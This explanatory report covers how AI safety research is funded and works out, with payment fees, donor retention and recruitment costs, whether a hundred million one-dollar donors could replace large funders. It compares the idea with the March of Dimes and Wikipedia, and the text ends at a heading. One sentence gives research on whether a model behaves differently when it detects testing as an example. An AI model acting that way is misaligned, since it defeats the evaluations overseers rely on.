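# Funding existential-risk and AI safety research through large numbers of small donors

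## Who pays for research on the risks of advanced AI

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Many of the people who pay for it worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The worry about AI is that people may build systems more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. A few very rich donors have paid for most of this research since it began in the early 2000s. Some people in the field have hoped to fund it instead through a very large number of small donors, at the extreme a hundred million people who each give a dollar a year.

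Funding was tiny at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI began working on the dangers of AI in 2005 and relied on a small group of private donors, the largest of whom was the investor Peter Thiel. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then the two largest groups working on global catastrophic risks in general, at about $1.1 million each. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025) collects older estimates for the whole field, ranging from about $9 million in 2017 to about $40 million in 2019. Philanthropists gave more than half a billion dollars in 2025.

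### What the money buys

Most of the funding is spent on people. McAleese estimates that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary, including taxes, insurance, office space, travel and computing. The multiple varies with the kind of work. In the tax returns he used, total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models. Donors also pay for conferences, fellowships and courses that bring new people into the field.

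Single grants can now be very large. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Redwood will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Coefficient also encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets and competitive salaries.

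Some of the money pays for advocacy, which includes lobbying, protests and media campaigns intended to change what governments, companies or the public do. Researchers try to find something out, such as whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Policy research can be hard to separate from advocacy, since the same think tank may publish a study of AI licensing and then urge legislators to adopt it. Campos and Schiff describe a shift towards policy after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, along with growing interest in public activism, including calls for a pause in AI development. Most published totals for "AI safety" combine research and advocacy, as do the totals below.

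### Small donors and large donors

Here, a small donor is someone who gives under $1,000 a year, and a large donor is a person or foundation that gives $1 million or more a year to the field. Many people fall between the two, such as a software founder who gives $100,000.

Estimates of how much ordinary individuals give are rough. Giving What We Can has more than 8,000 members, who have promised at least a tenth of their income to charity. McAleese guessed that they contribute about $1 million a year to AI safety and that other individuals give at least another $1 million. Not all of this is small-donor money, because a tenth of a professional salary is well over $1,000.

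### Yearly totals

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, is the most complete list of current giving. Manifund runs a website where people can fund AI safety projects. The dollar figures in the table are Manifund's, and the percentages are calculated from their total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
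| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 3% | $40M | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
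| Others on the list | $7M | 1% | $33M | 2% |
| Total | about $566M | | about $1,850M | |

A few dollars appear twice, because some of these funders give to each other. Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The $409 million in the table is the sum of the public grants listed under two of its funds. One of these funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, so the figure may include some work on other dangers, and it leaves out grants that Coefficient has not published. Coefficient's own figures cover a narrower range of work, namely technical safety, security and training. It committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A three-year grant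 counts in full in the year Coefficient approves it. Using $351 million instead of $409 million in the table would lower Coefficient's share for 2025 only slightly, to 69%. Its AI funding is growing steeply. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported just over $1 billion for all causes, from malaria to farm animals, and a year later the organisation expects to commit as much to AI alone.

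The 2026 column is much less reliable than the 2025 one. SFF has already named the groups it wants to fund, but Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants but had not published a list of them by November. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 rises from 54% to 62%.

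### The people behind the funds

Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, is the second funder named in most accounts of the field. He gives mainly through SFF, a programme in which outside evaluators recommend grants and the funder pays them. SFF recommended about $34 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* assigns 86% of that, or roughly $30 million, to AI. This makes Tallinn's share about 5% of the year's philanthropic total.

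In 2026 Moskovitz became SFF's second funder. According to Manifund, he is paying for $29.0 million of the main round and Tallinn for $34.1 million. Both men are also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme modelled on SFF's. The table therefore makes the funding sources look more independent than they are, since the money in three of its rows comes at least partly from Moskovitz.

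In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on research and advocacy about AI risk. This may be the largest single gift in the field's history, and it is more than all the 2025 giving in the table. McAleese left it out of his chart of yearly funding, which seems reasonable because FLI can spend the money over many years. By Manifund's count, FLI passed on only $7.1 million to other groups in 2025, a little over 1% of the table's total. The $7.1 million excludes what FLI spends on its own staff and campaigns.

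Large donors can also stop giving suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November, and McAleese notes that recipients had to return many of the later grants.

AI's fame since 2022 had not brought in many rich new donors by the middle of 2026. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation were long established. That could change if shareholders in AI companies start giving as much as Coefficient's chief executive expects (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

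### Governments and companies

The table covers philanthropy only. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) argues that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, drawing on a hand-compiled record of events and grants since 2005. It lists $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia.

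The funders' own figures contradict the claim. The government sums cover several years and total about $309 million. To avoid counting money twice, the *Genealogy* leaves out donors' yearly totals and includes only individually listed grants, which come to about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026. Coefficient alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Spread evenly from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, the government money comes to nearly $90 million a year. On that rough basis, governments supplied about 13% of the combined total in 2025, and including their money lowers Coefficient's share from 72% to about 62%. Some public programmes are also partly privately funded. McAleese points out that $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million came from Open Philanthropy.

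Company spending is harder to estimate, because AI companies do safety research in-house and seldom say what it costs. McAleese estimated it by multiplying the probable size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture by typical pay, then doubling the result to cover other costs. He got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. But he used a headcount of 164 for Anthropic, and actual spending is now almost certainly far higher.

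It is also unclear what counts as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as safety research but is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. A company could reasonably record spending on it as either safety or product development. Gifts from companies to outside researchers are easier to identify. According to Manifund, the chip maker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That figure is Nvidia's own valuation, and the gift includes no cash.

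### A critic's count

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and the media, has been adding up this money for years. She regards the groups that warn of extinction as a well-financed operation to spread panic. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she counted half a billion dollars since 2014 from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. By November 2025, her total had passed $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, had used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

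Her tally of October 2026 came to about $2.9 billion, some 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. It combines grants already made with projected ones, so it is neither a yearly figure nor a record of money spent. Still, the total is in line with what people sympathetic to the field have found. *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced a public database, also from Manifund, with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, and by November it had grown to $3.5 billion. Manifund warns that some of the entries are its own best guesses for funders who do not report their giving. Coefficient's share matches even more closely, at 71% against 72% in the table above, although the two percentages cover different periods. Weiss-Blatt and the people she criticises largely agree on where the money comes from, though they disagree about whether it does good.

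### Hundreds of donors, two of whom matter

Trace lists more than 800 funders, but a long list of donors shows little about which ones the recipients depend on. For example, suppose a charity spends $2 million a year, of which $100,000 comes from 400 people giving $250 each and the rest from two foundations giving $950,000 each. The charity can truthfully say that it has more than 400 supporters and that over 99% of them are private individuals. But if one foundation leaves, the charity loses nearly half its income and would need another 3,800 people giving $250 each to replace it.

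The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled gifts from many donors and had specialists choose the grants, depended less heavily on a single funder. In 2022 about half its money came from direct donations and about 40% from Open Philanthropy, according to McAleese. The next year Open Philanthropy gave it $3.1 million, and the fund paid out $6.67 million in grants. It was among the easiest places for a member of the public to support AI safety work, but it could still have lost close to half its budget if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving.

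In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient asked other donors to fund the field, but most of the big funders are looking for rich partners. Manifund reports that Coefficient wants to hear from people who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview advises donors who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving over $100,000. Lightcone Commons asks newcomers to consider giving at least $50,000 for a single round. Someone with $50 can give through Manifund's website or to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Together, those two expect to distribute about $12 million in 2026, less than 1% of the total in the table.

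## What a dollar a year from a hundred million people would take

A charity's gross income from small donors is N × g, where N is the number of donors and g is the amount each gives in a year. A hundred million people giving a dollar each would bring in $100 million a year. That is two and a half times the roughly $40 million the whole field had in 2019, but about 18% of what philanthropists gave in 2025 and a little over 5% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026.

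A hundred million dollars would still support about 1,000 researchers for a year at the stipends the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid. These were about $100,000 a year, so the fund expected roughly 10 person-years of work from every $1 million. But a stipend pays for one person and very little else. If the researchers were employees with salaries of the same amount, and each cost twice their salary, as McAleese estimates, the money would support about 500.

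Those numbers hold only if every dollar reaches a researcher, but payment companies would take part of each gift, and the charity would have to spend money to find the donors.

### Payment fees

Card processors usually charge a percentage of each payment plus a fixed sum, which takes a much larger share of a small gift. Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* gives a starting rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents for each successful card charge. At that rate, a $100 gift costs $3.20 to process, while a $1 gift costs 32.9 cents and leaves the charity with 67.1 cents. A hundred million $1 gifts would leave $67.1 million, enough for about 670 researchers on stipends.

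Charity discounts do little because they mostly lower the percentage fee rather than the fixed fee. According to the fundraising software company DoJiggy, eligible nonprofits can get a Stripe rate of 2.2% plus 30 cents. That saves them less than a cent on a $1 gift. PayPal (2026) charges 2.89% plus 49 cents for donations within the United States, so the charity would lose more than half of each dollar. Charities that PayPal has approved pay 1.99% plus the same 49 cents.

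| Tariff | Left from a $1 gift | Left from 100 million $1 gifts | Left from a $10 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe card rate: 2.9% + 30¢ | 67.1¢ | $67.1M | $9.41 |
| Stripe nonprofit card rate: 2.2% + 30¢ | 67.8¢ | $67.8M | $9.48 |
| PayPal donation rate: 2.89% + 49¢ | 48.1¢ | $48.1M | $9.22 |
| PayPal rate for approved charities: 1.99% + 49¢ | 49.0¢ | $49.0M | $9.31 |
| PayPal micropayments rate: 4.99% + 9¢ | 86.0¢ | $86.0M | $9.41 |
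| Bank debit: 0.8% | 99.2¢ | $99.2M | $9.92 |

The micropayments rate is meant for very small sums, and an organisation has to apply for it. It would raise the scheme's net income from $67 million to $86 million. When the Singularity Institute asked for one-dollar gifts through the website Philanthroper, a specialist company handled the payments to avoid what *Singularity Institute featured on Philanthroper* calls the "excessive fees" on small card and PayPal payments.

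Bank debits, which take money directly from the donor's account, look better still. PayPal and Stripe both charge 0.8% for them, capped at $5. (Stripe's rate is from NerdWallet's *Stripe Fees*.) But some debits fail, for instance because the account is empty, and PayPal charges $5 for each one that a bank returns, about as much as five successful gifts bring in. If more than about 2.2% of debits failed, the charity would do better with the micropayments rate. Above about 5.4%, even Stripe's ordinary card rate would be cheaper.

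Charities can also pay less in fixed fees by collecting less often. If a donor gives a dollar a month, twelve separate card payments at Stripe's standard rate leave the charity with $8.05 of the $12, while a single yearly payment leaves $11.35. A donor who gives only a dollar a year could pay for five years at once, which would leave the charity 91 cents of each dollar instead of 67, but fewer people might agree to give $5 at once.

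Phone billing, where a phone company adds the dollar to a customer's monthly bill, could avoid the fixed fee. The charity would receive more than from a standard card payment if the phone company kept less than about 33%, and more than at the micropayments rate if it kept less than about 14%.

Donations from abroad cost more to process. According to NerdWallet, Stripe charges 4.4% plus 30 cents for international cards, which leaves 65.6 cents of a dollar, and currency conversion can add another 1%. A scheme that needs a hundred million people would probably have to recruit in many countries, and would need local payment arrangements in most of them.

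### What one donor is worth

Some people who give once will give again, so a charity can afford to spend more than 67 cents to find a new donor. How much more depends on the retention rate, the share of one year's donors who give again the next year.

Call the percentage fee v, the fixed fee f and the retention rate r. Each gift leaves the charity with g(1 − v) − f. A new donor gives once for certain, gives in the second year with probability r, in the third year with probability r², and so on. The expected number of gifts is 1 + r + r² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r). The donor's lifetime net value is therefore:

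**V = (g(1 − v) − f) / (1 − r)**

For a $1 gift at Stripe's standard rate and a retention rate of 50%, V is 0.671 / 0.5, or about $1.34. The charity loses money if its acquisition cost, the amount it spends to win the donor, is higher than V.

With 50% retention, the charity would also have to replace 50 million donors every year to stay at a hundred million. Its yearly surplus would be the $67.1 million left after fees, minus the cost of recruiting those 50 million donors. If each new donor cost 50 cents to recruit, the charity would keep $42.1 million. At $1 each it would keep $17.1 million, and at $1.34 it would keep almost nothing.

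The formula leaves out the cost of staying in touch with donors. Email is cheap, but a first-class stamp costs more than the 67 cents the charity gets from a year's gift. The formula also counts a dollar received in five years as equal to a dollar today.

Published donor retention rates suggest that 50% is a fair round number, if slightly generous. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which follows about 7.8 million donors at more than 15,000 American nonprofits, found an overall rate of 43.3% in 2025 (NonProfit PRO, *Fundraising Growth in 2025 Continues to Mask a Shrinking Donor Base*). The software company Virtuous found a higher rate, 54.73%, at the 771 mid-sized and large nonprofits it studied (NonProfit PRO, *Median Gift Up 20% as Donors Who Stay Give More Often*, 2026).

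The formula assumes a constant retention rate, but new donors are much less likely to give again than established ones. The consultancy M+R's latest annual study of online fundraising covers 180 nonprofits (NonProfit PRO's *M+R Benchmarks 2026* (2026)). According to the marketing agency Emulent, the study found that 24% of first-time donors gave again the next year, compared with 66% of repeat donors. At those rates, the expected number of gifts from a new donor is 1 + 0.24/(1 − 0.66), or about 1.7, and a one-dollar donor is worth about $1.15.

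| Retention | Expected gifts per donor | Lifetime net value | New donors needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.3% (over 15,000 nonprofits) | 1.76 | $1.18 | 57 million |
| 24% after the first gift, then 66% (online donors) | 1.71 | $1.15 | 59 million |
| 50% (round number) | 2.00 | $1.34 | 50 million |
| 54.73% (mid-sized and large nonprofits) | 2.21 | $1.48 | 45 million |
| 71% (monthly donors) | 3.45 | $2.31 | 29 million |

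Most of the donors behind these rates gave far more than a dollar. People who give very little may be less attached to a charity. In the first quarter of 2026, donors who gave between $1 and $100 were the only group still shrinking, by 2.5% (NonProfit PRO's *Repeat and Recaptured Donors Power Growth on a Shrinking Donor Base* (2026)). But somebody who has agreed to an automatic charge of a dollar a year may never bother to cancel it, though some of these charges would stop when cards expired.

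### What it costs to find a donor

Recruiting a donor through advertising costs far more than the $1.34 that a one-dollar donor is worth. M+R's *2025 Benchmarks Infographic* (2025), which covers 2024, puts the advertising cost of one donation at $61 for search advertisements, the cheapest channel, and $1,040 for TikTok, the most expensive. Even the search figure is about 45 times the $1.34. Replacing 50 million donors a year at $61 each would cost about $3 billion, more than the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

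Charities pay these prices because their donors give much more than a dollar. Search advertisements brought in $2.23 for every dollar spent, which implies an average gift of about $136. The charities were also targeting people likely to give that much. An advertisement asking for a dollar would probably persuade more of the people who saw it, but it would have to persuade about 45 times as many to break even. Some of the donations probably came from existing supporters, so each new donor probably cost more than $61.

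Charities often begin by paying for leads, the contact details of people who might give later. The average lead cost $2.81 in 2025, according to the Center for Digital Action, so a charity would spend more than twice a one-dollar donor's lifetime value of $1.34 before asking for a donation. A thousand views cost $16.38 on social media and $3.64 for display advertisements, the banners and boxes on other websites, according to the same source. To break even, a charity would need one donor from about every 82 social media views or 368 display views.

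Advertisements about AI risk can attract much more attention than average. The advocacy project AIGSI × AISGF runs long posts as advertisements on Reddit and reports click-through rates of about 5%, with clicks costing as little as 10 cents. At that price $1.34 buys 13 clicks, so the scheme would break even if about one visitor in 13 gave a dollar. That rate is not implausible, since in M+R's 2024 data, 8% of people who reached a charity's main donation page on a phone gave, as did 11% of those on a desktop computer.

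With 10-cent clicks and an 8% conversion rate, each donor would cost $1.25 to recruit. The charity would net about 9 cents per recruit, or $4.6 million a year from a hundred million donors. But people who open a donation page have often already decided to give, while people who click on a Reddit post may only be curious. If one visitor in a hundred gave, each donor would cost $10. Ten cents was also the project's lowest price per click, and buying enough clicks to recruit 50 million donors a year would probably raise it.

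### How many people the charity would have to ask

If 1% of the people a charity asked gave (a 1% participation rate), it would have to ask 10 billion people to get a hundred million donors, and only about 8.3 billion are alive. If it asked everyone on Earth, including infants and people with no way to pay online, 1.2% would have to give. If it asked only Americans, about 29% would have to give.

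The Fundraising Effectiveness Project's 7.8 million donors support everything from food banks to universities. The scheme would need about 13 times as many people to give to a single cause.

AI risk has reached a large audience at least once. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop, came out in April 2025 and has had more than 9 million views. Including the articles, videos and posts about it, the scenario may have reached around 100 million people. If someone had asked each of them for a dollar and 1% had agreed, the appeal would have raised $1 million. Card fees would have reduced that to $671,000, enough to fund a little under seven researchers for a year.

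In M+R's figures for both 2024 and 2025, 0.05% of fundraising emails, or one in 2,000, produced a gift. At that rate, a hundred million gifts would require 200 billion emails. Charities sent each subscriber an average of 35 to 78 emails in 2024, depending on the type of charity. Even if a charity sent 78 a year and every one was an appeal, it would get about four gifts per hundred subscribers, so it would need about 2.6 billion subscribers.

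People are much more willing to sign something than to give money. TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising* (2026) reports a 1.4% response rate for advocacy emails, which ask the reader to do something like sign a petition or write to a legislator. This is 28 times the rate for fundraising emails. Only about 0.34% of the subscribers who took an advocacy action went on to give.

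### Other ways to reach $100 million

Larger gifts reduce the number of donors needed and let a charity spend more on finding each one. The table compares several ways to raise $100 million before fees. It assumes Stripe's standard card rate, 50% retention for yearly gifts, and the 71% retention that Emulent reports for monthly gifts. According to M+R, online gifts in 2024 averaged $126 for single gifts and $24 for monthly ones.

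| Gift | Donors needed | People to ask if 1% give | Left after card fees | Most the charity can spend per new donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a year | 100,000,000 | 10 billion | $67M | $1.34 |
| $10 a year | 10,000,000 | 1 billion | $94M | $19 |
| $126 a year | 794,000 | 79 million | $97M | $244 |
| $10 a month | 833,000 | 83 million | $94M | $389 |
| $24 a month | 347,000 | 35 million | $96M | $952 |
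| $5,000 a year | 20,000 | 2 million | $97M | $9,700 |
| $10 million a year | 10 | 1,000 | – | – |

Every row uses the same 1% rate only so that the rows can be compared. In practice, more people will agree to give $1 than $5,000, and fundraisers don't look for ten donors of $10 million each by writing to a thousand strangers.

If search advertising costs $61 per donor, it starts to pay for itself when people give about $32 a year. A $10 yearly gift is still too small, even though the card fee matters little at that size. A donor who gives $10 a month is worth about 290 times as much as one who gives a dollar a year, because they give 120 times as much each year, the fixed fee takes a smaller share of each gift, and monthly donors stay longer.

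To keep 833,000 monthly donors, a charity would need about 242,000 new ones each year. If each new donor cost $61, the charity would spend about $15 million a year and have $79 million left. The $61 figure is probably too optimistic, since most advertisements bring in single gifts. If the charity had to pay for five donations to find one monthly donor, each monthly donor would cost $305, and it would keep about $20 million a year plus whatever the other four people gave. Unlike the dollar scheme, the monthly scheme could therefore still raise more than it spent if the estimated acquisition cost were much too low.

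Finding 833,000 such people would still be hard. After years of recruiting, Giving What We Can did not pass 10,000 members until 2025, and its members give to many causes besides AI safety.

Raising the money from 20,000 people giving $5,000 each would require donors who are well off but not rich. They are not small donors by the definition used here, though they give far less than Coefficient Giving. *The Q4 2025 FEP Report Is Out! Here's What to Know* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that 3.4% of the donors in the Fundraising Effectiveness Project's data gave more than $5,000 in the year and accounted for 78.6% of the money. With 7.8 million donors in the data, that is about 265,000 people. The field would need to attract the equivalent of about one in 13 of them.

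Ten donors giving $10 million each would raise the same amount, and AI safety already has several funders of that size. On Manifund's figures, Coefficient's expected increase between 2025 and 2026 is about $590 million, nearly six times what the dollar scheme would raise before fees. For a fundraiser who can get a meeting with one more such donor, preparing for it will usually be a better use of time than starting to recruit a hundred million people.

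### Which assumptions matter most

Switching from PayPal's donation rate to bank debit could roughly double the scheme's income after fees, from $48 million to $99 million. Raising donor retention from 43.3% to 71%, the rate among monthly donors, would nearly double the lifetime value of a one-dollar donor, from $1.18 to $2.31.

Neither change comes close to covering the cost of advertising. With bank debits that never failed and 71% retention, a donor would be worth $3.42. That is just enough to buy a lead, but only about one eighteenth of the $61 it costs to get a donation through search advertising. At ordinary card rates, a one-dollar donor would have to keep giving for about 91 years to repay the $61.

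So the scheme depends mainly on whether the charity can reach people for almost nothing, perhaps by word of mouth. With 50% retention, the number of donors would hold steady without advertising if every two donors persuaded one new person to join each year. But the charity would first have to recruit the original hundred million. At that retention rate, with 50 million new donors a year, it would have 50 million after the first year, 75 million after the second and 87.5 million after the third.

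### What could rescue the scheme

A website or app with billions of users could ask each of them for a dollar at almost no cost, much as Wikipedia asks its readers for money. To reach a hundred million donors, it would need 3.3% of three billion users, or 10% of one billion. A company that already had its users' card details could also add the dollar to another purchase. The charity would then avoid a separate fixed fee and might keep about 97 cents.

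The company's owners would have to agree to this, and they could change their minds. Facebook fundraising by nonprofits in M+R's study fell by 42% in 2024. A charity that got all its donors through one platform would depend on that company's decisions as much as many AI safety groups depend on Coefficient's. Many of the largest platforms also belong to companies that develop AI. These companies might not want to raise money for research into AI's dangers, or might want a say in how the charity spent the money.

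Payroll giving would reduce transaction fees, because an employer takes a small sum from each participant's pay and sends the charity one combined payment. If a thousand employees gave a dollar each, a bank debit fee capped at $5 would come to half a cent per person. Donors would continue by default until they opted out or changed jobs, which should keep retention high. But to reach a hundred million donors, the charity would have to persuade thousands of companies to take part. Payroll giving seems better suited to donations of $10 a month, since signing up an employer takes the same work however much its staff give.

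A tax check-off is a box on a tax return that lets people send a small sum to a particular cause. The government already contacts every taxpayer and handles the payment. Americans file roughly 160 million individual returns a year, so a hundred million one-dollar gifts would require ticks on more than 60% of them, although a couple filing together could count as two donors. Legislators would first have to create the box, decide who received the money, and decide whether the dollar was an extra payment or came out of tax already owed. In the second case, ticking the box would cost the taxpayer nothing and more people would probably do it, but the money would be government funding, not a donation.

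## Three causes that raised money from millions: polio, Wikipedia and ALS

Charities outside AI have raised more than $100 million in a year, in today's money, by asking the general public for small gifts. The March of Dimes did it for polio in the 1940s, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, does it every year. The ALS Association did it once, in the summer of 2014, when people poured ice water over their heads to raise money for research on ALS, a fatal nerve disease. All three had ways to reach the public that cost far less than search advertising.

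### Dimes for the White House

Polio is a viral disease that can paralyse people, many of them children. Franklin Roosevelt caught it in 1921, twelve years before he became president, and in 1926 he bought a spa in Warm Springs, Georgia, where he had often gone to ease his symptoms. The foundation that ran the spa lost donations in the Depression, so in 1933 it hired a publicist, Carl Byoir, according to EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins*. Byoir's first campaign was a nationwide party for Roosevelt's birthday in January 1934. The National Archives' *The dimes that saved lives* (2011) reports that 4,376 communities joined in and raised over $1 million. Later birthday balls raised about $1 million a year, which Warm Springs shared with the communities that held them, according to the National Archives' *Found in the Archives* (2013).

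In 1938 Roosevelt set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now called the March of Dimes, to help patients across the country and pay for research. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to mail a dime to the White House. He told them that a million people sending one dime each would make $100,000. By the end of January the White House had received 2,680,000 dimes, or $268,000, according to Time.

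There were probably far fewer donors than dimes. Roosevelt described envelopes containing "dimes and quarters and even dollar bills", and Roosevelt House says tens of thousands of pieces of mail arrived. If 100,000 letters brought in all the money, each held $2.68 on average. A history blog, Potus Geeks' *Presidents and Pandemics*, gives the total as only $85,000. By either figure, the appeal raised far less than a year's birthday balls.

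The dime Cantor asked for in 1938 was worth about $2.30 in today's money. Donors paid the postage to mail their coins, and no payment company took a cut.

In 1945 the annual drive raised $18.9 million, about 70 times as much as the first radio appeal. That was about 13.5 cents for each of the roughly 140 million people in the United States. Consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since, so the drive raised the equivalent of $340 million, or about $2.40 a person. A hundred million people giving a dollar each would raise less than a third of that. The March of Dimes is good evidence that the public of a single country can pay for something on this scale, though some donors must have given much more than a dime.

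Volunteers collected much of the money. Potus Geeks counts more than 3,100 county chapters, about one for every county in the country. Philanthropy Roundtable describes collection cans on diner counters, in cinemas and in schools. PBS published a 1952 photograph of a volunteer taking a donation from a bus driver. A charity that had to pay people to collect dimes in cinemas would soon have spent more than it raised.

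Most of the money went to patient care and a smaller part to research. Donors did not have to choose between the two, and many could have known a child whose treatment the foundation was paying for. Collecting donations in cans on diner counters would have been much harder for virology alone.

Spending the research money was also difficult. Harry Weaver, the foundation's research director from 1946 to 1953, found that medical schools were reluctant to accept his large grants, which were often bigger than the budget for all of a school's other activities combined. A school that took one had to find more space, hire administrators and technicians, and pay higher utility bills. In 1950 Weaver introduced "indirect costs", an allowance for these expenses on top of the research itself, according to *The Cost of Slashing Indirect Costs of Research*. McAleese's estimate of the cost of an AI safety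 researcher includes similar overheads.

The foundation funded and administered the work on both main polio vaccines, Jonas Salk's and Albert Sabin's, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Mailed Dimes ‘By The Truck Load’ to FDR’s White House*. It also organised and paid for the 1954 field trial of Salk's vaccine, which involved about 1.8 million schoolchildren. On 12 April 1955 it announced that the vaccine was safe and effective (*Epidemics to eradication*). Donors had waited 17 years since the first radio appeal, but in the meantime the foundation could point to the patients it was helping.

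### Wikipedia's readers

The Wikimedia Foundation asks for money mainly in banners at the top of Wikipedia's pages, where people are already reading. Its American tax return, *Form 990*, reports $187.6 million in gifts for the year to June 2025, or 91% of its revenue. The foundation spent $21.8 million on fundraising, about 12 cents for each dollar given. The charities in M+R's study spent about 45 cents on search advertisements for each dollar the ads brought in.

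Wikimedia spent only $10,358 of its fundraising budget on advertising, because its own websites supply the audience. They get more than 18 billion page views a month, so the year's gifts come to about 87 cents per thousand views. That is only a rough average, since most of those views carried no banner and some of the money came in by other routes. But a charity that bought the same number of views as display advertisements, at the $3.64 per thousand that the Center for Digital Action reports, would pay about $786 million a year and lose roughly $600 million if it raised the same amount per view.

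The average donation is about $11, according to the Wikimedia Foundation (2025). If that average covers all the money on the tax return, the Foundation received about 17 million gifts in the year. The number of donors was smaller, since a monthly donor makes twelve gifts a year.

Processing fees came to $8.25 million, or 4.4% of the money given. This is close to the 4.9% that Stripe's nonprofit rate would take from an $11 gift, and larger gifts would bring the average down. If the same 17 million gifts had been a dollar each, the foundation would have kept about $11.6 million after Stripe's fees. Its other fundraising costs were $13.6 million, so it would have lost money. It could have saved some of those costs by ignoring large donors, and more people would probably have given if asked for only a dollar. Still, even a charity with one of the world's biggest websites does far better by asking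 for $11 than for $1.

Wikimedia can also test its wording more precisely than almost any other charity, by showing different banners to readers at random and comparing the results. If one reader in a thousand gives and a new wording raises that rate by a twentieth, detecting the improvement takes about 6.4 million readers per version. This follows from a common rule of thumb, 16 × p(1 − p)/d², where p is the donation rate and d is the difference to be detected. At 18 billion page views a month, Wikipedia gets enough views for the whole test in about half an hour. A charity with a mailing list of 50,000 could not detect improvements this small, so it could not build up dozens of them over the years as Wikimedia can.

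#### How much comes from large donors

No private donor gave more than 2% of Wikimedia's total support, the tax authorities' threshold, over the five years to June 2025. That support came to $904 million, so one person could still have given $3 million every year without exceeding the threshold. Even so, Wikimedia relies far less on any single private donor than existential-risk and AI safety research relies on Coefficient Giving.

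Banners have become less important. Lappen (2024), in *Highlights from the fiscal year 2023–2024 Wikimedia Foundation and Wikimedia Endowment audit*, wrote that the foundation had for several years expected banners to bring in less than half of donations. Email and large gifts were both supplying a growing share. The separate Wikimedia Endowment, a permanent investment fund for the projects, received $11.9 million in donations in the year to June 2025, according to the Wikimedia Foundation (2026). Some of the endowment's money comes from bequests.

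#### What readers pay for

Wikimedia spent $190 million in the year, including $109 million on pay and benefits and $29 million on grants, many of them to Wikipedia groups in other countries. It estimates that more than 265,000 volunteers contribute. Readers who donate are therefore paying to maintain something they may have used that morning and that volunteers largely made for free. Because they aren't paying for research, Wikimedia doesn't have to persuade them that their money will lead to a discovery.

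The foundation depends on people continuing to visit Wikipedia. Wikimedia reported in October 2025 that human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. AI chatbots and search engines may be one reason, since they can answer people's questions without sending them to the page where the banner appears.

Readers may also doubt that the foundation needs the money. In December 2026 a British appeal led to an online backlash over its reserves (IBTimes UK, *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves*, 2026). The foundation replied that it needed continuing support for infrastructure, security and the cost of automated traffic. According to its tax return, its net assets in June 2025 were $297 million, enough for about 19 months of spending. Many charities would call that prudent, but it makes asking readers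 for a few pounds awkward.

### The Ice Bucket Challenge

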